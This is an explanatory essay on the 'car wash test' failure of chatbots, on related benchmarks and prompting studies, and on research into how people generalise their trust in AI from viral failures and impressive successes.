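STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a format job candidates use to structure interview answers. It makes the model write down what the user is trying to achieve before it recommends anything, so the stated goal can influence the recommendation. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and as getting the person there in the three failures. The facts about the user helped less, even though they included that the car was parked in the driveway.

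The improvement from 0% to 85% is far too large to be chance. Jo also attributes another 10 points to the user facts and 5 to the further background, but the scores of 17, 19 and 20 out of 20 are too close together to support that. STAR contains nothing about cars, and a company could use the same wording for every request, so it counts as guidance rather than part of the answer. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore answer the question, although Opper's ten runs had shown no sign that it could. STAR also raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.9 seconds.

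The gain didn't carry over to a real product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the same short STAR prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in 20 of 20 runs and then in 100 of 100. Jo then tested InterviewMate's current prompt, which contains the same STAR instructions among more than 60 lines about style, length and the use of exact numbers. With that prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

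Jo's explanation is that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" make the model answer before it reasons. In one manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR and then explained that the car had to be driven there after all. But in most of the measured runs, the model missed this point altogether. The scoring program found no mention that the car had to be at the car wash in replies with the first profile, and found it in only seven replies with the second.

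The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, so it differed from the short one in more than length. Jo didn't vary length, role and order separately, or test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions. The experiment shows that a method can work perfectly alone and fail inside a product, but not why. Jo therefore withdrew the first paper's suggestion that its results supported InterviewMate's design. If the order of answer and reasoning matters, it could also have affected Opper's test, whose description doesn't specify which the models wrote first.

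### Does a model that answers "drive" take the car into account?

A model might recommend driving because it worked out that the car must be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the question so that walking is correct. The person now only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so they don't need the car. A model that takes the car into account should change its answer, while one that simply favours driving will not.

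The researchers first varied the distance. They took seven models that anyone can download and measured how likely each was to continue the question with "walk" rather than "drive", without letting it reason first. Their score is

s = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive").

A score above zero means the model prefers walking. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, for trips to the car wash and, as a comparison, trips to a coffee shop. For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows, because walking makes sense only when the shop is near. For the car wash, the score should be below zero at every distance.

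In all seven models, the car wash score instead fell with distance much as the coffee score did, but it was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The need to bring the car acted as one more reason to drive, which a short distance could outweigh. Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

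GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, so it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1. Its car wash curve was on average 2.5 lower. Subtracting 2.5 from 0.9 gives −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. The model got the car wash right because it had little preference for walking in the first place.

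The same model answered "drive" only once in ten runs of Opper's test, which used a distance of 50 metres and asked for reasoning. The distance experiment measures immediate answers, and a model that reasons first may behave differently. The experiment also covers only trips to wash a car, fill a petrol tank or replace a flat tyre. Li and colleagues say their results describe how the answers change, not what happens inside the models.

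The researchers then tested ten models, including commercial ones, on 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two versions of each question differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp", where only the couch is too heavy to carry. Before the test, at least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version. Each model answered each version seven times, choosing between two options.

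| | Correct when the hidden requirement applies | Acts as if it applies when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the best figure in the first column, but Li and colleagues rank it fourth of the ten models when they count both versions. Subtracting the second column from the first gives what they call selectivity, which would be zero for a model that always assumed a hidden requirement. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model more selective than the raters, and only slightly. The raters' figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters had largely agreed.

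Questions of the car wash type, where something has to be brought along, remained the hardest. The models chose correctly in 73% of runs on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% on the other types, and GPT-5.4 did so in 47%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly chose "drive" 46% of the time on average. The versions tested were available in July 2026, five months after the original question spread. The raters had agreed on the answers, so unclear questions are unlikely to explain the errors.

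The tyre question also tests whether models learned more than the answer to a famous riddle. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says the original question no longer works because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned." That was at best partly true in May, when one blogger tried the question again in new chats and judged 21 of 51 replies to be failures (chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*), although the replies from Microsoft's Copilot came from a different prompt. A system can also look the answer up. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a Hacker News discussion of Opper's results, one user reports asking Google's search about the question and getting an AI answer that identified the "Car Wash Test" and explained why most AI systems fail it.

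Paired questions also cast doubt on some prompting remedies. Jo never asked a version where "walk" was the right answer, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would also have scored 100%. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, including one that, like STAR, asks the model to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering did not change its accuracy on questions with a hidden requirement, but made it assume such a requirement more often on questions that had none.

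### Requests that cannot be carried out

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same weakness using requests that are impossible to fulfil. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, which appeared in July 2026, contains 1,145 requests that hide an impossible premise among numbers and practical details. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a lighter 50 metres under water or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The correct reply points out the problem instead of providing a plan or a calculation.

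The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of requests, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The models avoided it less often when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

Wu and colleagues make clear that these rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They had a strong reasoning model attempt each candidate request and kept the ones it failed. If it noticed the hidden problem, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. The final selection gave extra weight to the most serious failures. A benchmark built this way is useful for finding and studying a weakness, but a low score is partly due to how the requests were selected.

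SaliTrap also lacks the paired questions that Li and colleagues recommend. Every request in it is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues found that telling two models to check whether a task was feasible greatly improved their scores, but the benchmark can't show whether the same instruction would make them reject reasonable requests.

The researchers also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. For four models, they took cases in which the model had mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway, and asked again in two ways. One version spelled out the problem, and the other asked only about the underlying fact, without the task. All four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time with each version. The second version is better evidence of what the models know, because spelling out the problem gives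 the answer away. Its results suggest that a model can know that a slotted spoon won't hold water and still calculate how many trips to make with it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is a failure of elicitation, not competence. Their evidence supports this only for replies that had already mentioned the problem. Ten of the 12 models more often carried out the whole request without mentioning any problem, and the researchers didn't retest those cases. The models may well have had the knowledge in those cases too, but the experiment doesn't show it.

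The paper also overstates how often GLM-5.1 went along with the request after recognising the trap. It reports 86.2%, but this leaves out the replies in which the model recognised the trap and refused straight away. GLM-5.1 recognised the trap but complied in 44.0% of all requests, and avoided the trap in 27.1%. By those figures, it complied in about 62% of the cases in which it recognised the trap.

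### Why the failure became famous

People share an AI system's answer because it is funny or alarming, and hardly anyone posts a correct answer to an easy question. Suppose a chatbot answers a million ordinary questions a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It gives 1,000 wrong answers a day, and a few of them will be absurd enough to share. If its error rate were ten times lower, it would still give 100. Social media could look much the same in both cases, so a shared failure is very weak evidence of how often the system fails.

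Repeating the question, as Opper and Jo did, doesn't remove this selection, because they chose a question that chatbots were already known to get wrong. Opper's 20% is the average success rate on that one question, and a model's success rate on the questions its users normally ask could be far higher.

News reports can also get the details of a result wrong. Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026), a Japanese report on Opper's test, gives GPT-5's success rate as 30%, which was its failure rate. Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, a Romanian report, states that the models did not face a forced choice when they did, and that condition may have affected every model's score.

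### Evidence about the floor and the frontier

The car wash failure is evidence about what AI systems can reliably do. The question describes an ordinary errand in ordinary words, and many models repeatedly got it wrong on their default settings. Users can't count on those models to notice an unstated requirement, even an obvious one. Li and colleagues found the same problem with many other everyday questions, although they also found models that nearly always noticed such requirements.

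The failure is much weaker evidence about the frontier. Sonnet 4.5 went from never answering correctly to almost always doing so, with no change to the model. One riddle is also a poor guide to which model is more capable. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored ten out of ten on Opper's test, while GPT-5.2, a much newer and stronger model, scored zero. That result is not a good reason to choose Flash Lite over GPT-5.2 for a hard programming job.

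A sceptic can reply that needing a special prompt is itself a limitation. People don't need coaching in interview technique before they can answer the question. A user who knew that the short distance would mislead the model would already know the answer, and users can't tell which of their other questions need similar help. The sceptic is right about what AI systems can reliably do. InterviewMate's long prompt shows that a method that works perfectly in a test may still not help users in the product they use.

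The reply is weaker against a fix that users don't have to think about. A company can add a general instruction to every request or let the model reason for longer, and if this works across many kinds of question, it also improves what the model can do reliably. The company has to test the fix on questions without a hidden requirement too, because it may replace one mistake with another. The short prompts that Li and colleagues tested mostly didn't help. But DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters on Li and colleagues' questions without any special prompt, so not all language models have this limitation.

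### Counting letters and putting glue on pizza

Two earlier failures became just as famous but had different causes. In 2024, many chatbots said that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. A language model receives a word as one or more tokens rather than as separate letters, so it can't count the letters directly. It does much better if it spells the word out first or runs a line of code. Later models that reason before answering usually got "strawberry" right, but models could still miscount letters in other words. In August 2025, users found that GPT-5 sometimes counted three b's in "blueberry".

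In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the ordinary search results, suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Asking the model to reason about its task might not have helped, because the error was largely that it treated a joke as a reliable source. Google removed the answer and limited the use of satire and posts by ordinary users. A few weeks later, AI Overviews were again recommending an amount of glue to people who asked how much to put on a pizza, this time citing a news article about the original mistake.

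## How people generalise from the successes and failures they see

Someone who has seen a chatbot recommend walking to a car wash may later have to decide whether to let it check a contract. The two tasks have little in common, and she has no test results for contracts. She may judge the chatbot as she would a colleague and conclude that if it gets such an easy question wrong, it can't be trusted with a hard one. This is human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. Economists have tested how people draw such conclusions and when the conclusions are wrong.

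### Why an easy mistake seems so revealing

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, model this reasoning in two parts. In the first, a person judging an agent, human or artificial, assumes that it has one general ability, θ, and that each task has one level of difficulty, δ. The agent's chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a very hard task is strong evidence of high ability because weak agents hardly ever solve such tasks, and failure on a very easy task is strong evidence of low ability because strong agents hardly ever fail them. Designers of school examinations use similar assumptions to estimate students' ability.

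For example, a parent hires a mathematics tutor who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong tutor solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak tutor solves 90% and 10%. The parent sees the tutor attempt one problem and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the tutor is strong.

| What the tutor did | Chance that the tutor is strong |
|---|---|
| Solved a hard problem | 86% |
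| Solved an easy problem | 52% |
| Failed a hard problem | 31% |
| Failed an easy problem | 9% |

The failure on an easy problem also lowers the parent's expectations for hard ones. Before seeing anything, she would have given the tutor a 35% chance of solving a hard problem, but now she gives it 15%.

The second part of the model is the projection. When people judge how difficult a task is for an AI system, they use a mixture of human and AI difficulty:

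perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

At λ = 0, people know which tasks are hard for the system, and at λ = 1, they assume the same tasks are hard for it as for humans.

The parent's reasoning is sound for a human tutor. It is also sound for an AI system if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the system, and if one ability determines its results on all of them. The reasoning fails when different tasks are hard for the system than for people. A language model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may still be good at algebra. If a system fails a fifth of the problems people find easy and a fifth of those they find hard, failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

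The assumption of a single ability also leaves no room for a system with a low floor and a high frontier.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error in itself. Most users know little about how a system works or what it was trained on, and their experience of other people is at least a starting point. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for people and judged each kind of task separately would avoid the false conclusions but take much longer to learn what the system can do.

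### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults, recruited online, who got a problem wrong. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results, although with one run per problem they could have missed a weak relationship.

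They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve a problem, then estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got it right. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. Neither group knew about the other, so nothing prompted the participants to compare people with machines.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average |
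|---|---|---|---|
| Expected of a person | 85% | 30% | 64% |
| Expected of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT's actual result | about 80% | about 80% | 82% |

On average, people predicted ChatGPT's performance almost exactly right, but they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. They seem to have thought of it as a very good human mathematician, since their expectations fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as those of the most optimistic tenth of people predicting a person's results.

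In the next part of the experiment, participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, either easy or hard, and then revised their prediction. As the model implies, solving a hard problem raised expectations more than solving an easy one, by about 13 percentage points at the measured rate. Failing an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than failing a hard one. Difficulty mattered more after a success, perhaps partly because participants were always predicting the result on a hard problem, which resembles another hard problem more than an easy one.

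The evidence about ChatGPT 3.5's abilities is old. Current models would probably solve nearly all these school problems, so this test would no longer show a mismatch between what is hard for models and what is hard for people. But mismatches remain elsewhere, since newer models still missed tyre and car wash questions that hardly any human raters missed. The evidence about the participants' judgement doesn't go out of date with the model, though people who have used chatbots for three more years may judge them differently.

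### Delegating everything or nothing

Projection can also lead a business to use AI for the wrong tasks. Suppose an AI system is better than a firm's staff at tasks people find hard but worse at tasks people find easy. The firm should give the hard tasks to the AI and the easy ones to the staff. But a manager who projects fully and sees the system beat the staff at the hard tasks will conclude that it has more ability and must be better at the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a manager never settles on dividing the work, even when that is the most profitable choice. She may also settle on using no AI, because she then never sees results that could change her mind. In an extension of their model where the technology improves over time, managers who project adopt AI too late and then use it for too many tasks.

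The researchers tested this with 60 problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People had solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI's success rate was 66% on both. For each problem, participants chose a person or the AI, saw whether their choice had succeeded, and earned a few cents if it had. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

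Dividing the work correctly would produce 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average (7.8 from people and 6.6 from the AI). Giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1. Overusing the AI was therefore a small mistake here, and a much smaller one than refusing to use it.

One group saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw a "black box" described without any human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave all the work to the AI and 55% divided the work correctly, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

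Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the neutral presentation also reduced overuse, but it didn't increase the share who divided the work correctly. Many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers stated the school level in the second sample. They also chose the success rates to make overuse likely, so 34% is not an estimate of how often real firms make this mistake. Because the two presentations differed in several ways, it's unclear from the experiment whether the name, the logo or the typing mattered most. The black box lowered expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in overuse remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

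Later research also suggests that the way AI is presented affects how people think about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) surveyed people about 40 mental capacities that language models might have. Believing that a system has intentions differs from believing that it finds long division hard, so the survey supports Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation only indirectly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, reports a separate tendency that it calls self-projection, in which people's own choices shape what they expect an AI system to choose.

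### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one of a set of prepared answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

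The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing in different words and received answers that parents had rated equally useless. One answer in each pair was much stranger, meaning that parents thought a reasonable person would be much less likely to misunderstand the question in that way. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three helpful conversations followed by two failures. About half saw the more understandable failures and the rest saw the stranger ones.

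Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the strange answers. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw the understandable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the experiment is much better evidence about the choice of link than about later use.

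Users rate most of Dewey's answers as very useful, so a strange mistake is not a sign that the chatbot is generally bad. The strange mistakes that people react to most strongly may even be less dangerous than ordinary ones. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food notices the mistake at once, but she might act on a less obvious one.

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that companies could take these reactions into account in training, since some mistakes damage trust more than others. Removing the strange mistakes could bring users' expectations closer to the truth, but replacing them with plausible ones would make users trust the system more without giving them any better reason to.

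### Which answers change people's minds

Even when people project, a failure may leave some of their expectations unchanged. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model.

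For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy is unlikely to affect what they expect in arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux think this fits their model if people assume that mathematics and physics draw on one ability and literature on another.

To learn more from each participant, Vafa and colleagues increasingly selected pairs of questions that were likely to change people's minds. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise such pairs. Given one pair that had changed most people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified them 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was correct managed 60%. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways, which depend on what the questions are about.

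BERT predicts that people are more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32% of pairs). Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs, because the training data contained so many pairs that changed people's minds. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly affects expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer changes them, as the basic mistake did in the example of the tutor.

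### How a stronger model can do worse

If people choose which questions to give a model, its success depends on their choices as well as its ability. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve hard calculus may assume it can do all mathematics.

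With 100 questions of each kind, the results would be as follows.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100, all arithmetic | 300, of all three kinds |
| Right | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Share right | 100% | 67% |

The second model has a lower success rate but answered twice as many questions correctly. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the models are equally useful, since 200 − 100 = 100. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the second model does far more harm than good. A user who knew about the gap would get 200 right answers and no wrong ones from the second model.

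Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing which questions to give each model makes the weaker one perform better. The proof doesn't show how often real users choose questions that way.

The researchers tested whether real models have this problem by comparing eight models' answers with the expectations BERT predicted people would have. Each model's score rises when people are confident about questions it gets right and doubtful about questions it gets wrong. The columns below represent users who would rely on a model only if they thought it at least 50%, 90% or 99% likely to be right. The score depends more on wrong answers as this threshold rises.

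| | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 was the best at 50% and the worst at 99%, where the much smaller Alpaca was best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. A wrong answer there counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. People gave either model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. Because the score is an average, it also barely improves when GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. The result therefore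 suggests that people are slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes, not that they would suffer more of them.

All eight models are now old, and the same ranking may not hold for current ones. The human judgments also date from 2024 or earlier, and Vafa and colleagues expect that the way people generalise may change as they get to know language models better.

### Algorithm aversion and failures that spread

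In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people react to the mistakes of statistical forecasting algorithms. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a person. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person.

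This differs from human projection, because people who simply treated a machine as a person would lose the same amount of trust in either after the same mistake. People may lose more trust in the machine because they expect it to be perfect. A single error disproves that expectation, but not the expectation that someone will usually be right. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT gave it exactly a 100% chance of being right, compared with 14% of the predictions about a person.

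People may be more tolerant of imperfect algorithms if they keep some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The same might be true of a chatbot whose drafts a user can edit, but these studies didn't test that.

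Dreyfuss and Raux also mention opposite findings from research on "algorithm appreciation", including work by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in which people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain the conflict, because it makes people too pessimistic after some results and too optimistic after others. *Knowing Less About AI Makes People More Open to Having It* (Longoni, Appel and Tully, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. People therefore do not always dislike algorithms, and whether they do seems to depend on what they have seen and what they know.

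A failure can also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on AI in government, including its use in benefit allocation and law enforcement. People generalised an AI system's failure more broadly than a human failure. For example, someone who learns that one state's software wrongly refused benefits may distrust another state's software, but would be less likely to distrust one clerk because of another clerk's mistake. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to see members of a group they don't belong to as alike. The result held across several policy areas, but the studies concerned government services, not chatbots.

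Generalising from one AI system to another is sometimes reasonable. Two products may run on the same model, and models from different companies are often trained on similar kinds of data with similar methods. Most of the models in Opper's car wash test gave the wrong answer, so someone who had seen one fail would have been right to expect most of the others to fail too. But people can easily generalise too far. For example, a clip of OpenAI's free voice assistant fumbling a question is weak evidence about the company's coding agent.

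### How long a change of mind lasts

None of these experiments measured the lasting effect of a viral clip. Most recorded what people believed moments after they saw a result. The parenting study followed participants for three weeks, but it tracked only whether they used one chatbot, not what they thought of AI. It also showed every participant three successes before the failures, whereas a viewer on social media may see only the failure.

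A clip could have less effect than the laboratory results suggest if people forget it, or if they use the system themselves and find it helpful. It could have more effect if they see the same failure many times and hear about it from friends. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI before a clip spreads and again months later, and compare those who saw it with similar people who didn't.

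Experience doesn't necessarily correct a false belief. In the delegation experiment, participants got feedback on 60 choices, and a third of the Morgan group still gave all the work to the AI. A person who stops using a chatbot after seeing a clip gets no feedback. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who misjudge AI, also examines whether such misjudgements disappear as workers see more results.

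What people say about AI can differ from what they do with it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) gave participants four tasks and the option of using AI on each. On the easy versions, predicted use averaged 20%, but actual use was 38%. So if people say they trust AI less after watching a clip, their use of it might fall less than their stated trust, or not at all.

### Expecting too much after an impressive result

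The same reasoning makes people too optimistic after an impressive success. In the tutor example, a parent who sees the tutor solve one hard problem would expect it to solve 98% of easy ones. That is a reasonable guess for a human tutor, but ChatGPT 3.5 solved hard problems about as often as easy ones and would have failed about one easy problem in five.

Vafa and colleagues give two examples from Llama-2 (70B). The model correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football team, then failed at an almost identical question. The two football questions are equally hard for a person, so people would expect the same result on both, but a system with an uneven success rate can pass one and fail the other.

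Demonstrations can mislead because the people who make them choose what to show. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, a company that runs it ten times has a 97% chance of recording at least one success. Viewers who see only a successful run may take it for the normal result. Viral failures are also selected, but they make systems look less reliable than they are.

Trusting AI too much can make people worse at their jobs. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and may easily do the tasks it failed. But the consultants couldn't tell which tasks GPT-4 could do, and people using a stronger model will have the same problem as long as it fails at tasks that look like the ones it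 can do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) links both kinds of error to what he calls folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology. Some people dismiss language models as "just autocomplete", and others see them as something close to minds. Each view mistakes something true about the systems for the whole truth. Lin recommends asking which specific tasks a given system can reliably perform, and with which tools and settings. He also warns against taking fluent writing as a sign of beliefs or desires. An airline following this advice might be impressed by an agent that rebuilt a complicated itinerary in a demonstration, but it would still test whether the agent can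 correct the spelling of a passenger's name.

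## Which AI systems people have used, and what they believe AI can do

People can disagree about AI because they have used different systems or used the same system for different work. Karpathy gave both explanations in his April 2026 post about the voice assistant that fumbled simple questions. According to The Decoder, he described one group who had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. A second group uses the latest models in coding tools for professional programming, mathematics and research, where he thinks progress this year has been massive.

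The second explanation would apply even if everyone had the best model. Willison quotes Karpathy's two reasons why AI has improved fastest at technical work. First, reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a training program can reward a model for code by running tests on the code, but judging a wedding speech automatically is much harder. Second, businesses pay well for technical work, so AI companies assign most of their staff to making models better at it. Someone who pays for the best model and uses it to plan dinners may therefore notice little change from one year to the next.

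Usage data can show whether people use the systems and do the tasks that Karpathy describes, but not whether this is why they hold their opinions.

### Free and paid systems

Few ChatGPT users pay for it. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), a page for marketers, cites OpenAI as the source for more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users early in the year. In January, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* reported more than 800 million weekly users. These figures suggest that roughly 7% of users paid.

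Even fewer regularly used models that reason before answering. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to choose such a model from a menu. That month, according to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). More people than this had tried one at some point, since someone who uses a reasoning model once a month isn't counted on most days. The figures are also more than a year old.

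GPT-5 introduced a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each question, and users who reach their limit get a smaller version (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5*). One person can therefore get answers from several models, all called GPT-5, without knowing which one made a mistake.

People who pay for an AI system may still not see what it can do. OpenAI found that, among users on the same Plus plan, those at the 95th percentile used seven times as much "thinking" as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. If the same people account for both figures, they send a little over twice as many messages as the median user and also ask harder questions or choose to have the model reason more.

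heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises this comparison. "Thinking" here means the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI treats as a sign of productive use, and OpenAI itself would benefit most if people used more of them. This is a good objection to the claim that heavy users get more done, because a model can spend thousands of tokens on a pointless question. It matters less here, since token counts are a reasonable way to tell who has seen a model reason at length.

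Karpathy is therefore right that most people have little experience of the strongest systems. But none of these figures include users' opinions, so they can't establish that this is why people doubt AI. Better models also give people reasons for doubt. For example, Claude Opus 4.7, a leading paid model at the time, told Karpathy to walk to the car wash.

### The tasks people bring to chatbots

The best-known data on how people use ChatGPT come from a study that OpenAI published in 2025. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with a hobby, made up about 29% of messages. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information together made up nearly 80%, while only 4.2% were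 about computer programming. Work messages also grew during the year, but more slowly. The shift toward non-work use came mainly from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users.

Most conversations with ChatGPT were therefore about things for which no program can easily compute a reward. But the 4.2% is too low as a measure of how much programming people do with AI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that its consumer data leave out Codex and the products for companies and schools, so a programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex is no longer counted. Message counts also don't measure the amount of work involved, since a single request to a coding agent can start an hour of work, while planning a dinner may take ten messages. OpenAI now publishes usage data through the third quarter of 2026, which are a better source for current shares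 than the 2025 study.

Some employees use AI for coding far more than others, even inside companies that pay for AI. In OpenAI figures on its business customers, reported by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, employees at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median user. The gap was largest for coding tasks, at 17-fold.

It is less clear that AI has improved more slowly at everyday tasks. METR's November update supports Karpathy, since it found models weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) summarises an annual report from Stanford University that gives a more mixed picture. In the research it covers, AI raised productivity by 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, and by up to 72% in marketing teams. The effects were weaker or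 negative in tasks that needed more judgement. Karpathy's explanation would not have predicted the largest gain in marketing, because nobody can check marketing copy by running tests on it. But these figures measure how much AI helps workers, not how quickly models are improving, and a model that has hardly improved in a year may still save a marketing team a lot of time.

### Expert users are a selected group too

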